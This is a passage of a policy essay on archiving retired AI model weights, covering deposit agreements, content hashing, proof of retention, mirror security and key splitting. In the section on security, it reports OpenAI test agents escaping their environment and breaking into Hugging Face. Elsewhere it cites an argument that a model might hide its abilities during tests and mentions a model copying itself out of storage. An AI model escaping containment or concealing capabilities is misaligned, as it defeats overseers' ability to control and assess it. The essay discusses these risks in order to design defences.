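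Developers also have strong reasons to refuse, the first of which is the risk of theft. Training a frontier model can cost hundreds of millions of dollars, while the archive budgeted earlier would spend $7.2 million a year. If someone stole the weights from the archive, the archive could never compensate the developer, and nobody could recall the stolen file.

Developers worry about competition even after a model has lost its customers. The files would show how the model's layers are arranged and which tricks made it cheaper to run, and the developer may still use these in its current models. Researchers who only send the model questions would learn little of this, but the archive's engineers would see all of it.

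Company lawyers would add that a deposit leaves evidence with a third party. A plaintiff could ask a court to let experts test the archived model, perhaps for passages copied from a novel, after the developer had lawfully deleted its own copy. Regulators sometimes order companies to delete models. In 2021 the US Federal Trade Commission required Everalbum, a photo storage company, to delete face recognition models it had trained on customers' pictures without proper consent. A developer that received such an order would need the archive's copy destroyed too, so the deposit agreement has to specify who can demand deletion and what proof they must provide.

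Developers who fear embarrassing findings could distort the collection without openly refusing to take part. A company might deposit the models it was proud of and leave out the one that flattered users into delusions. Historians would then see only the models that made their developers look good. The best remedy is for each developer to sign an agreement to deposit every model it releases publicly over the next several years, before anyone knows which ones will turn out badly.

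For these reasons, few developers of leading closed models are likely to volunteer today. Anthropic is the most likely exception because it has already accepted preservation as a goal. Pressure from large customers could bring in others and would be easier to arrange than a new law.

### When to hand them over

At release, the developer's engineers know exactly which files the model needs, and the company is usually financially healthy. If the archive received the weights then, almost nothing that happened later would cause them to be lost. But the weights are also worth most to a thief at release, and few developers would accept the risk of depositing them, even if they kept a share of the decryption key.

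Retirement is a better time to deposit most models. The developer loses little business by parting with a copy, and it has to decide what to do with the files anyway. Anthropic gives at least 60 days' notice before retiring a model, which is long enough to transfer even a very large one and test the copy while the original still works. But the company may fail before then, or the people who understand the model may leave. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, which had developed the chatbot Pi. Inflection survived, but a company in that position could have trouble explaining its old models to an archivist.

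The worst time to arrange a deposit is after a company becomes insolvent. Whoever takes charge of a bankrupt company must raise as much money as possible for its creditors, and can't simply give valuable weights to a charity. In the United States, a court can also undo gifts that an insolvent company made in the two years before its bankruptcy. The weights are probably on rented servers, whose owner may delete them if nobody pays the bill. The archive would have to negotiate with a liquidator who knew little about AI models, while the engineers who could help were looking for new jobs.

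The most practical arrangement is to sign the agreement at release and transfer the files at retirement. The agreement could require an earlier transfer if the developer misses a loan payment or its cash falls below six months of expenses, since both usually happen some time before a bankruptcy. It should treat the archive's copy as a service the developer has paid for through the deposit fee proposed earlier. A court would find a paid service harder to undo than a last-minute gift, though the founders would need an insolvency lawyer to confirm this in each country.

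### What a deposit must contain

A developer could deposit all of a model's weights in good faith and still leave the archive with something nobody could run, because weights don't work by themselves. The parts below would make a usable deposit.

| Part | What it does | What happens without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Hold what the model learned in training | There is no model |
| Tokenizer | Splits text into fragments and gives each a number | The model receives scrambled text |
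| Configuration | Gives the number, size and order of the layers | Engineers have to guess how the weights fit together |
| Prompt format and default settings | Mark where each speaker's turn begins and set how random the answers are | Answers get worse or vary more than they did for users |
| System prompts, with dates | Give the model standing instructions that users may not see | The model behaves unlike the product people used |
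| Safety filters | Block some requests and answers, often using separate models | Researchers see answers that users never got |
| Tools and routing | Let the model search the web or run code, and choose which model answers | Researchers can't repeat tasks that relied on them |
| Serving code | Runs the model on particular chips | Engineers must write a replacement and hope it matches |
| Documentation | Explains how the developer trained, tested and changed the model | Researchers can misread their results |
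| Test questions with recorded answers | Show how the original behaved | Nobody can tell whether the restored model works properly |

The weights should be in the format the developer used to serve customers, ideally with an uncompressed copy if that format was compressed.

System prompts can matter as much as the weights. In May 2025 xAI's chatbot Grok began telling users about "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions, which xAI blamed on an unauthorised change to the system prompt. Someone who restored the model's weights without the altered prompt would see no sign of this behaviour. System prompts take up very little storage, so a developer has no good practical reason to leave them out, though it may have to remove a customer's confidential instructions.

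The serving code can change a model's answers too. Anthropic reported in September 2025 that three bugs in its serving systems had made some of Claude's answers worse over several weeks, even though the company had not changed the model. To reproduce what a user saw that August, an archive would need both the faulty code and the corrected version, with a record of when each was in use. Developers will be reluctant to hand over this code because they use it for their newest models. As a fair compromise, the developer could write a simple, slow program that runs the old model and gives matching answers. This would keep the company's best engineering secret, and researchers can put up with a slow model.

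A single product name can cover several models. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT in August 2025, a router sent easy questions to a fast model and hard ones to a model that reasoned for longer. A deposit labelled "GPT-5" that contained only one of these models would mislead anyone trying to repeat a study done in ChatGPT.

Documentation needs to cover how the developer built the model as well as how to run it. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that missing information about a model's construction and deployment threatens the conclusions researchers draw from it. For example, if a model answers a reasoning puzzle correctly, a psychologist needs to know whether the puzzle was in its training data. The developer may be unable to deposit that data, which can be enormous and full of other people's copyrighted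 work. It could still deposit a description of the sources, the date collection ended, and an index that lets the archive's staff check whether a text was included.

Before accepting a deposit, the archive should install everything on clean machines with no connection to the developer and try to run the model. It should send test questions, including some it chose itself, to both the restored model and the one still in public use, and compare the answers. Small differences are normal because chips round numbers differently, so the agreement should specify how much variation counts as a match. If the test fails while the original is still running, the developer's engineers can look for the missing file.

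## Identifying a model and proving it has been kept

A researcher who uses an archived model in 2046 needs to verify that its files haven't changed since the developer deposited them, and to tell readers exactly which files they were. Software Heritage makes both possible for source code by computing each file's identifier from its content. This method also works for weights, though it leaves some gaps. It also allows an alternative to the model archive, in which developers keep their own weights and regularly prove in public that they still have them.

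### How a file gets its identifier

A hash function turns a file of any size into a fixed-length number called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, while changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can find two different files that share a hash, so the hash can identify the file.

Software Heritage's identifiers, SWHIDs, use a hash function called SHA-1. The SWHID specification's *Core identifiers* gives the recipe. Take a file that contains the words "hello world" and a line break, which makes 12 characters. The software puts a header in front of them, consisting of the word "blob" (for a plain file), a space, the length "12" and a null character. It then computes the SHA-1 hash of all 20 characters and writes it as 40 digits and letters. The full identifier is:

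`swh:1:cnt:3b18e512dba79e4c8300dd08aeb37f8e728b8dad`

The parts before the hash are the scheme's name, its version and the type of object, here the content of a file. Without the line break, the hash would begin with 95d09f2b instead of 3b18e512.

A file's name and location don't affect its SWHID, the identifier Software Heritage uses, so two libraries that have never been in contact get the same identifier for the same text. By contrast, an agency has to assign each ISBN and record which book it belongs to. Software Heritage's scheme became an international standard in April 2025. According to the standard, ISO/IEC (2025), anyone with a copy of a file can compute its SWHID and check its integrity without a registry or central authority. Someone who has only the identifier still needs an archive to find the file.

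### Folders, histories and shared files

A folder also has an identifier, which is the hash of a list that gives the name, access rights and identifier of everything inside it. A change to one file therefore changes the identifier of its folder, then of the folder above, and so on upwards. A commit, which is a developer's record of the whole project at one moment, is identified by a hash that covers the identifier of the main folder, the author, the date, a message and the identifiers of the commits before it. The top level is a snapshot, which lists where each branch, or line of development, stood when the crawler visited.

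Computer scientists call this structure a Merkle graph, after Ralph Merkle, who invented hash trees. Software Heritage's graph has about 50 billion objects and a trillion links between them. If the identifier at the top matches an earlier record, everything below it must match too. One line in a scientific paper can therefore identify a project with thousands of files and its entire history.

The same identifiers save space. Before storing a file, the archive computes its hash and checks whether it already has that file. Many projects include the GPL licence, but the archive needs only one copy. In a lecture in Lyon in February 2026, Zacchiroli showed how this works for a small project that the crawler visited three times in one afternoon. Nothing had changed by the second visit, so the archive recorded only the time. By the third, he had moved the source code to a new folder. The archive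 stored the new commit, folder list and snapshot, and linked them to files it already had.

### When a depositor might cheat

SHA-1 no longer meets the standard for a good hash function. In 2017 researchers demonstrated a practical collision, meaning two different files with the same SHA-1 hash, as Tadi, Gopalachari and colleagues (2026) note in *Merkle-Tree-Based Verifiable Public Data Auditing for Cloud Object Storage Using Smart Contracts*. By 2020 cryptographers could produce collisions between files with quite different beginnings, for an estimated $45,000 in rented computing.

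These attacks work only for someone who makes both files. Nobody has found a practical way to take an existing file, such as the Apollo 11 guidance code, and create another with the same SHA-1 hash. Software Heritage copies published code, which was rarely written to deceive an archive, so the weakness has been mostly a nuisance. In 2025 the archive had to adapt its software to load projects containing files with colliding SHA-1 hashes.

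A developer who deposits a model also creates the file, and might have a reason to cheat. For example, a developer expecting a lawsuit could prepare the real weights and a harmless substitute with the same SHA-1 hash, then let outsiders confirm the real model's identifier. Years later it could deposit the substitute, and the SWHID would match the one they confirmed.

A model archive should therefore record a second fingerprint from SHA-256, a newer hash function with no known collisions. Finding a collision would take about 2<sup>128</sup> steps, far more than all the world's computers could perform.

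SHA-256 may weaken too over the life of an archive, and AI might speed this up. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports that the US government sees no immediate and widespread threat from AI companies' recent discoveries in cryptography. A simple precaution is for the archive to check the file against its SHA-256 fingerprint while that fingerprint is still sound, compute another with a newer function, and publish both.

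### What an independent copy catches

*Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, a Télécom Paris study by Rapaport, Pautet and colleagues (2025), provides the best evidence of what these identifiers can do. Git lets programmers rewrite old commits. Zacchiroli, who co-wrote the study, told the archive's sponsors that hosting sites keep no record of these rewrites. Someone who downloads a project after a rewrite sees only the altered history.

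The researchers started from an August 2024 copy of the archive's graph, which covered more than 310 million projects. They left out 199 million that the crawler had visited fewer than twice, and a small number that didn't use Git. For the remaining 111 million, they compared each snapshot with the next to find commits that had disappeared. They found missing commits in 1.22 million projects, or 1.1%.

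Each commit's hash covers the commits before it, so rewriting one changes the identifiers of all that follow. Including these later changes, the researchers found 12.5 billion alterations, which they traced to 8.7 million commits that developers had altered directly. Of these commits, 77% had changes to their files, 13% had changes only to details such as the author or date, and the rest had just moved to another branch.

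About 38% of the alterations were on branches used to propose changes, where tidying up is normal. Another 11% were on main branches, which users expect to stay as they are. Altered histories were more common in popular projects. They occurred in 3.3% of projects with a thousand or more "stars", GitHub's version of a like, compared with 0.3% of those with at most one.

The licence changes matter most to users. In 32,169 projects, developers had retroactively altered licence files on the main branch. Among the changes for which the researchers could identify the terms before and after, 79% were minor, but 14% replaced the licence completely. A company that had relied on the old terms might need the archive's copy to prove that those terms had applied.

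Zacchiroli co-founded the archive, so he has an interest in showing that it is useful. But the researchers published their data and code, so others can check the count. The count is probably too low, because the crawler misses anything a developer adds and removes between visits.

A list of old identifiers would have been enough to show that 1.22 million histories had changed, but the researchers needed the file itself to find out what an old licence said. Similarly, a fingerprint can show that a model has been replaced, but restoring the original requires a copy.

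### Fingerprints for weights

Hashing a model is quick. In tests by Tadi and colleagues, an ordinary computer hashed 49 megabytes in a twentieth of a second, which is about a gigabyte a second. At that speed, a 2-terabyte model would take just over half an hour. The archive could put the weights, tokenizer, settings and documentation in one folder and publish the folder's SWHID and its SHA-256 equivalent.

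Two copies of a model can have different fingerprints even though they contain the same weights, if the weights were split into a different number of files or saved in a different order. *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression* (Wang, Lan and colleagues, 2025) reports this problem with safetensors, a common file format in which many models list their parts alphabetically instead of in the original order. An archive could also fingerprint each tensor, a table of weights that the model uses together, so that researchers could match the tensors even after somebody had repackaged the files.

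A more serious limitation is that a hash identifies a file's contents but doesn't establish their history. If a developer deposits a file labelled "GPT-4o", the hash can show in 2046 that the file hasn't changed, but not that it was the model ChatGPT's users talked to. Software Heritage has less trouble with this because its crawler fetches code from the same public address as everyone else.

### Few identical files to share

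Storing identical files only once also saves less space for models than for source code, even though most uploaded models are variants of a few originals. Fine-tuning typically changes many weights by tiny amounts, and any change gives a tensor or file a new hash.

Wang and colleagues checked 5.7 million model files on Hugging Face, which took up 11.9 petabytes. About a fifth of the files were exact duplicates, but removing them would have saved only 8.2% of the space. They then compared finer methods on a sample of 1,742 models.

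| What the system stores only once | Space saved |
|---|---|
| Identical files | 3.8% |
| Identical layers | 7.5% |
| Identical tensors | 11.1% |
| Identical chunks of any part of a file | 12.1% |
| Identical files and tensors, with other weights compressed, mostly as differences from a related model | 49.5% |

An earlier study of 900 models, *Everything You Always Wanted to Know About Storage Compressibility* (2024), found much the same, with duplicate layers making up 5.72% of the storage. Collections of near-identical files are an exception. Hugging Face almost halved the storage needed for one 191-gigabyte project by storing its repeated chunks only once.

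The method in the last row compares a fine-tuned model with its original and records which bits differ. Most bits match, so the record is mostly zeros and compresses well, and the archive can still restore the exact file. The 49.5% may be optimistic, because all the models in the sample came from five popular families. An archive that lost the original model would also lose every variant it had stored this way.

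An archive that begins with models trained from scratch can largely ignore all this. In Wang and colleagues' count, original and fine-tuned language models took up 3,269 terabytes in total. The originals accounted for only about 26 of those, which would cost very little to store whole.

### Proving that the weights still exist

Advocates of preserving weights have suggested that developers could use fingerprints to make promises like Anthropic's checkable. They call this proof of retention.

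In the simplest version, the developer cuts the weights into blocks when it releases a model. A 2-terabyte model gives 2 million blocks of one megabyte each. The developer hashes every block, then repeatedly hashes the results in pairs until a single hash, called the root, is left. It publishes the root somewhere it can't change it later. Tadi and colleagues used a blockchain, but several national libraries could hold the root equally well.

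Every month, a public source of random numbers would determine which blocks are checked. The developer would produce those blocks, along with the 21 or so hashes that connect each one to the root, and anyone could recompute the root from them. If a block were missing or altered, the calculation could not give the right root.

The developer must have no say in the choice of blocks, or it could keep only the ones it planned to show. It must also produce the blocks themselves, not just their hashes. The hashes of all 2 million blocks take up just 64 megabytes, so the developer could otherwise keep those and delete the model.

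Tadi and colleagues tested a system like this on up to 10,000 small files. It detected all 2,205 files they had altered in one set of tests and all 830 they had deleted in another, with no false alarms. This shows that their program works, but the mathematics guarantees nearly perfect detection whenever the auditor checks every file. The practical question is how few checks are enough to detect changes and deletions reliably.

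### How many checks are enough?

If a fraction *p* of the blocks is missing, a random check has a 1 − *p* chance of hitting a good block, and the chance that *c* checks all hit good blocks is about (1 − *p*)<sup>*c*</sup>. With 1% of the blocks missing and 460 checks, that is 0.99<sup>460</sup>, or just under 0.01, so the auditor has a 99% chance of finding the loss. *Remote Data Checking Using Provable Data Possession*, by Ateniese, Burns and colleagues, gives this example for a file of 10,000 blocks, but the number of checks needed depends strongly on the fraction missing and hardly at all on the size of the file.

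| Share of blocks missing | Checks for a 99% chance of finding a loss |
|---|---|
| Half | 7 |
| 10% | 44 |
| 1% | 460 |
| 0.1% | 4,600 |
| One block in 2 million | 1,980,000 |

A developer that deleted a model to save space would be caught at once. One round of 460 checks has a 37% chance of detecting a loss of 0.1%, but a year of monthly rounds has a more than 99% chance. A single missing block would probably go unnoticed for decades, since 30 years of monthly rounds have only about an 8% chance of finding it.

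Losing one megabyte can matter because it might contain information the software needs to read the rest of the file. A developer that wanted to make an embarrassing model useless while still passing its checks could deliberately destroy a few such blocks.

The remedy is an error-correcting code, which adds redundant blocks so that the archive or developer can rebuild the file from an incomplete set. For example, with 11% more storage, any 90% of the blocks could be enough to restore everything. The developer could then repair small losses. The model would be destroyed only if more than a tenth of the blocks were lost, and 44 checks would probably reveal a loss that large. Ateniese and colleagues calculate that, with reasonable settings, such a code cuts the chance of an undetected harmful loss from about one in a hundred to one in ten billion.

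To save computing time, engineers often apply the code to small groups of blocks. A cheat who knew which blocks were grouped together could delete a whole group without losing much of the file, so an outside auditor would have to check how the developer had arranged the code.

### Do the checks leak the weights?

The simple version of proof of retention reveals part of the file, although supporters sometimes say it reveals nothing. If the developer publishes 460 one-megabyte blocks a month, outsiders will have about 8% of the model after thirty years. Smaller blocks reveal less, because the number of checks stays the same. With 4-kilobyte blocks, the total falls to about 660 megabytes, or 0.03% of the model. That probably wouldn't help a competitor much, but a cautious company might still refuse.

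Ateniese and colleagues use tags to avoid sending blocks. In their design, a customer uses a secret key to compute a tag for each block of a file, then leaves the file and tags with a storage company. When the customer later asks about 460 blocks, the company combines those blocks and their tags into one reply of just over a thousand bits, which the customer can check without seeing the blocks.

This scheme would have to change to prove retention, because the developer would be both the customer and the storage company. If the developer held the secret key, it could make up valid replies after deleting the model. An outsider would have to hold the key and compute the tags, which means running a program once over all the weights at the developer's premises.

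In some versions, each short reply contains a weighted sum of the chosen blocks, so an auditor who collected enough sums over the same blocks could work out their contents. Tadi and colleagues describe later schemes in which the storage company masks its replies to prevent this. Alternatively, the developer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it has blocks matching the published root without revealing them. This takes much more computing than an ordinary hash, but it should be practical for a few hundred small blocks a month. It also needs no secret key, so it is probably the best fit for closed weights.

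### The auditor's part

None of these schemes can detect that a developer has registered the wrong data. A developer could register two terabytes of zeros, keep them, and pass every check for thirty years. Tadi and colleagues acknowledge that their system can't protect against a wrong root.

An auditor could close most of this gap on the day of release. The auditor would work at the developer's premises, so that the weights never left the building, and compute the root from the files that the company's servers load. The auditor would then run the model from those files on a few hundred test questions. Meanwhile, a colleague would put the same questions to the public product through ordinary customer accounts, so that the developer couldn't recognise the test questions and send them to a different model. If the answers matched closely enough, the auditor would sign a public statement linking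 the root to the product's name and the date.

As with the test of a deposited model, the match would never be perfect. The test would easily expose a file of zeros or a much smaller model. It might not distinguish this week's version from last week's, since they would answer most questions alike. The auditor would also have to repeat the test whenever the developer updated the model.

Developers can publish roots without waiting for auditors. If a company registered a root today, other people could save the public model's answers, and an auditor who got access years later could test whether the registered file reproduced them. The company would have committed to that file before it knew which answers people had saved.

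Auditors may soon be available. In September 2026, the Trump administration and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord that covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In December, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to have minimum standards for their internal controls in place by 31 January 2027. No date has been set for the auditors to finish their work (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*).

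These auditors could do the job, but the published commitments don't include it. According to The Jerusalem Post, they are to monitor model safety, and the planned controls cover alignment and models getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Those are problems with models in use, so a retired model on a disk would probably fall outside the auditors' work. It is also unclear whether they will be able to run the companies' models themselves or will mainly review documents.

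If auditors get direct access, certifying a root would add little to their work. The hashing takes about half an hour, and a full day of test questions on sixteen rented chips would cost around $1,150 at the price assumed in the earlier budget. A model archive could write a standard clause for the auditors' contracts and publish the signed statements, even before any developer trusted it with weights.

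The companies will presumably choose and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be accommodating. A careless auditor is also unlikely to be caught if no outsider can ever run the model. The auditor's statement would be more believable if a second auditor repeated the test or the archive's staff watched it.

### What a developer's proof cannot replace

Together, an auditor's statement and monthly checks would let outsiders test a promise like Anthropic's without creating a second copy for thieves to steal. This is a strong reason to prefer proof of retention to a deposit for a new frontier model, or for an old one that could help someone build a weapon. Proof of retention also requires much less of the developer, so more companies might agree to it.

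But a proof doesn't give researchers access to the model. The hospital researcher who wants to repeat an experiment from 2025 would learn that the weights still exist but would need the developer's permission to use them.

A proof also doesn't preserve a model after its developer closes. If the company went bankrupt, the monthly proofs would stop, and the public would find out only after a liquidator had sold or deleted the weights. Even a solvent company could delete the model the day after passing a check. The checks don't show how many copies exist, so a company with a single copy on an ageing disk would pass until the disk failed.

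Developers could therefore keep proving that they hold a model from its release until its retirement, then deposit a copy. The deposit agreement could treat one missed proof as a reason to inspect the files immediately and, if they are still there, to transfer them early. After the deposit, the archive should publish the same kind of proof for each copy it holds, so that the developer can check that the archive has kept it.

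## Protecting the copies and deciding who may use them

Software Heritage protects its collection mainly by letting other institutions copy all of it. Its *Mirror Network* opens with Thomas Jefferson's advice to save old records "not by vaults and locks" but by making so many copies that no accident could destroy them all. An archive of closed weights would also need to restrict access, and each extra copy would add another site to secure.

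### Mirrors in Italy and Greece

A mirror is a complete copy of the archive that another institution runs independently, under an agreement with Software Heritage. ENEA, Italy's national agency for energy and new technologies, opened the first one to the public in December 2023, four years after announcing it. GRNET, the state company that runs Greece's research network, followed in September 2025. According to Software Heritage (2025), GRNET took 12 months to copy more than 20 billion files, or over 600 a second. Model weights would copy faster because they come in a few very large files. Five hundred models of 2 terabytes each would take about three months over a one-gigabit connection.

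The University of Duisburg-Essen in Germany is preparing a third mirror. Its vice-rector reported in February, in Software Heritage's *University of Duisburg-Essen* (2026), that a state ministry had granted the money to build it. Software Heritage's *Mirrors* still listed only ENEA and GRNET in June, and the university doesn't appear to have announced a launch since.

Software Heritage has only two mirrors after ten years, partly because hosting one is such a large job. Its *Hosting a mirror* puts the files at about 3.6 petabytes in December 2025, growing by 750 terabytes a year. At the $60 a terabyte assumed in the earlier budget, the files alone would cost $216,000 in the first year and $45,000 more each year after that. A host also needs a large database, staff to run the mirror, and a legal process for handling removal requests. Software Heritage asks each host to commit for at least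 three years. GRNET has committed until May 2028 and is paying from its own resources while it looks for other funding.

If the main archive closed, the mirrors would keep the code readable, but they would stop growing. They don't accept deposits, and when someone asks them to save new code, they pass the request to the main archive. Because the archive's software is open source, ENEA or GRNET could in principle take over collecting code, but either would need many more staff.

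The mirrors are also less independent of one another than they could be. Software Heritage's *Ethical Charter for Mirrors* aims for copies on different technologies, under different institutions and in different jurisdictions. ENEA and GRNET are public bodies in different countries, but both are in the European Union, as is Duisburg-Essen. A fire in Bologna would not damage the other copies, but an EU law requiring the removal of some kind of code would apply to all of them.

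### Why copies help code and endanger weights

Mirrors of public code have to let anyone browse them, which makes mirroring more attractive. The host gets a useful service for its own researchers, readers get a faster connection, and anyone who checks a file against its SWHID may notice damage. Because the code is already free to download, a thief would gain nothing by breaking in to copy it.

For closed weights, each additional copy makes the model less likely to be lost but more likely to be stolen. Suppose that every site has a 1% chance each year of losing its copy and a 1% chance of having it stolen, that all these events are independent, and that the archive replaces a lost copy within the year. With one site, the chance of losing the model within thirty years is 26%, and so is the chance of a theft. With three sites, the chance of losing every copy falls to about 0.003%, but the chance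 of at least one theft rises to 60%. Nobody knows the real percentages, but whatever they are, the archive can't recall a stolen copy the way it can replace a lost one from another site.

Variety among mirrors, which Software Heritage rightly encourages, also reduces the risk of loss but increases the risk of theft. If three sites use different software, a fault in one product won't destroy all three copies, but a thief can target the weakest of the three systems.

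A model archive should therefore hold fewer complete copies than would be ideal for a code archive, perhaps two. The developer's own copy serves as a third, without giving thieves another target, as long as the developer is still in business and proving that it has kept the weights.

### What guarding frontier weights would take

The usual measure of how well model weights are protected comes from a 2024 report by RAND, an American research institute. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary of the report by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report, lists 38 distinct ways to attack and five security levels. A developer at level 1 can stop amateurs, level 3 should stop criminal gangs and dishonest employees, and level 5 is meant to withstand a government that has made stealing the weights a top priority.

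The companies themselves are some way from level 5. The speaker in *Security*, a talk on the website of the research organisation FAR.AI, estimated that most leading developers were finishing level 2 or settling into level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap* also puts them at roughly level 3. Both are outsiders' estimates, since companies don't publish their security levels. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed public case of stolen model weights up to December 2025, but warned that current security may not stop sophisticated attackers.

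*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a first draft that drew on security staff from leading developers, gives the most detailed account of level 5. It is designed to defend against an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The developer must keep the models on a network with no outside connection. The weights stay in an enclave on that network, within a single building, where computers run only approved programs and the hardware limits how fast data can leave. The building must meet American government standards for rooms that hold secret intelligence, with double doors to stop people slipping in behind others and shielding against radio signals that could leak information.

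The staffing requirements are just as demanding. Only staff who have passed the strictest vetting may enter the most sensitive areas unescorted, and they must go in pairs. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether a private organisation can vet people well enough without a government's help. They also find that today's AI chips lack some of the protection they want, and that manufacturers will need years to add it.

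An archive with a staff of about twenty, like Software Heritage's, could not do this for a model it runs. By the earlier estimate, filling one post day and night takes five people, so keeping a vetted pair on hand at only two sites would take all twenty. The archive could rent space in a building that already meets the standard, but many such buildings belong to governments or their contractors, and a developer would again have to ask who could order the weights released.

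An archive that only stores a model can protect it more easily than a developer can. A developer has to train its models and serve customers, so thousands of chips must be able to read the weights. The archive can encrypt the weights, write them to disks, and lock the disks in a safe with no network connection. A dishonest employee could still steal the disks, but a remote hacker couldn't reach them. A retired model doesn't need protection from a billion-dollar operation if a freely downloadable model already matches it, because there is little reason to steal it. Level 3 is an ambitious but plausible goal for a small archive that runs such models, and the archive should refuse models that need more protection.

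Even ordinary criminals and badly supervised software now threaten organisations that hold models for others. Fireworks, which runs AI models for business customers, suffered two breaches in October 2026. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that in the second, criminals reached its development machines through a cloud provider and took datasets and billing records. *OpenAI blames hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that in July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing left their test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the agents reached internal datasets and passwords, but there was no sign that they had altered the public models.

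The agents had entered through a malicious dataset that Hugging Face's computers processed automatically. A model archive that installs and tests whatever depositors send would run the same risk, so it should open each new deposit on a machine that cannot reach the rest of the collection.

### Weights too dangerous to keep

Good security doesn't resolve Haggstrom's objection that some weights are too dangerous to keep. He considers developers' pre-release tests close to worthless, partly because a capable model might hide what it can do. If someone discovers a dangerous ability later, he wants the company to be able to destroy the model at once. A promise to keep the weights would make that harder.

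The simplest way to meet Haggstrom's complaint about unconditional promises is for the archive to promise to keep everything except a model whose theft would endanger many lives. The difficulty is deciding who may use this exception. A developer facing a lawsuit could call an embarrassing model dangerous, and a government could do the same with a model that had revealed something about its own agencies. The archive's staff might also overreact to an alarming news story, since nobody would blame them for deleting too much.

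When Software Heritage removes something from its main archive, its mirrors must hide their copies as soon as possible, but they don't delete anything until they have reviewed the reasons under their own country's law. Software Heritage's *Takedown notices on mirrors* gives the example of youtube-dl, a video downloader that GitHub removed and Software Heritage would have kept. A model archive could likewise cut off access to a suspect model within minutes and take a few weeks to decide whether to destroy it. The final decision could require the agreement of both the archive's board and an outside panel of weapons and security experts, and the archive could publish its reasons as far as safety allows.

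Another possible reply is to store the model offline, much as governments kept the smallpox virus in two guarded laboratories, one American and one Russian, after the disease was eradicated. They have argued ever since about destroying it. Offline storage makes it very hard for a remote attacker to take the weights, or for the AI to copy itself out. It protects much less against a bribed guard or a government that controls the building. A thief can also copy weights as easily as any other file, whereas growing a stolen virus takes a laboratory and skilled people.

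Deletion also destroys evidence. If a model had helped someone plan an attack, investigators would want to know whether it gave the crucial step unprompted or only because the user tricked it, and whether its developer should have noticed the danger. Safety researchers would want to know how the ability arose so they could test for it in the next model. Saved conversations would answer only some of these questions. The loss would be worst if the archive destroyed its copy while a criminal still had one, because then only the criminal could study the model.

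This strongly supports keeping one copy, but gives little reason to make a second. The developer already has the weights and the staff who understand them, so it could isolate the model while investigators worked and prove each month that it had not deleted the evidence. The danger of theft should shrink over the years as freely available models catch up, though defences against a particular weapon may not improve as quickly. A model archive should accept Haggstrom's argument as a reason to refuse such a model for now. If the archive learns of the danger after the deposit, it should isolate the model at once, and delete it if the panel finds that the archive cannot guard it.

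The archive also needs a quick way to delete a model held at several sites. If it encrypts every copy with the same key, it can make them all unreadable by destroying that key.

### Dividing the key

Encryption scrambles the weights so that nobody can read them without a key, which is a large number that someone has to keep. If only the archive has the keys, one corrupt director could open every model, or a court could order the archive to do so. But leaving a key only with the developer would make the archive's copy useless once the developer disappears.

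Secret sharing, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, avoids both problems by dividing the key among several holders. It works because two points determine a straight line, while any number of lines can pass through one point.

Suppose the secret key is 7. The archive picks another number at random, say 4, and draws the line 7 + 4*x*. The secret is the height of the line where *x* is 0. Each holder gets the line's height at a different value of *x*. All the arithmetic is modulo 13, which means dividing by 13 and keeping only the remainder.

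| Holder | *x* | 7 + 4*x* | Share (remainder after dividing by 13) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | 1 | 11 | 11 |
| Archive | 2 | 15 | 2 |
| A national library abroad | 3 | 19 | 6 |

Any two holders can recover the key, which is the line's height at *x* = 0. For the archive and the library, the height goes from 2 to 6 as *x* goes from 2 to 3, so the slope is 4. Going back two steps from the archive's height of 2 gives 2 − 8 = −6, which is 7 modulo 13. For the developer and the archive, the height goes from 11 to 2 in one step, a change of −9, which is also 4 modulo 13. Going back one step from 11 gives 7 again.

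A single holder learns nothing about the secret. The developer knows that the line passes through 11 at *x* = 1, but for each possible secret from 0 to 12, exactly one line passes through that point. If the secret were 0, the line would climb by 11 at each step, and if it were 1, by 10. Since the archive chose the climb at random, all 13 secrets remain equally likely. A real key would be a number of about 77 digits and would need a larger prime than 13, but the calculation is the same.

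The three holders in the table would suit a model archive. While the developer is in business, it and the archive can open a model together. If the developer goes bankrupt, the archive and the library can open the model without it. A court that seizes only the archive's share can't read the model. Any two holders can delete the model everywhere by destroying their shares and any other copies of the key.

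Holders can also replace their shares without changing the key. If the archive draws a new line, 7 + 9*x*, the shares become 3, 12 and 8. A thief who stole the developer's old share, 11, and later the archive's new one, 12, would calculate a secret of 10 instead of 7. If the holders replace their shares every year and destroy the old ones, a thief has to get two shares in the same year.

### What a divided key leaves unsolved

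The archive and the library could secretly agree to open a model without permission. A stricter rule makes this harder but increases the risk of losing the model. If any three of five holders can recover the key, three must conspire instead of two, but losing three shares still makes the model permanently unreadable. If all five must take part, a conspiracy is very difficult, but one forgotten password is enough to make the model unreadable. Whichever rule the founder chooses, the holders should at least be in different countries and have different funders.

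A share of the key can be lost when a library replaces its computers or when the only employee who knew where the share was retires. Bankruptcy is worse, because the liquidator may not know that the developer held a share, or may try to sell it. The holders should test their shares every year by opening a small dummy file whose key is divided in the same way, which avoids exposing the key to a real model.

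The arrangement also protects the weights only in storage. To run a model, two holders must recover the key, and the computer must then decrypt the weights into its chips' memory. An engineer who controls that computer could copy them. Thiergart and colleagues therefore want chips with memory that the rest of the computer cannot access.

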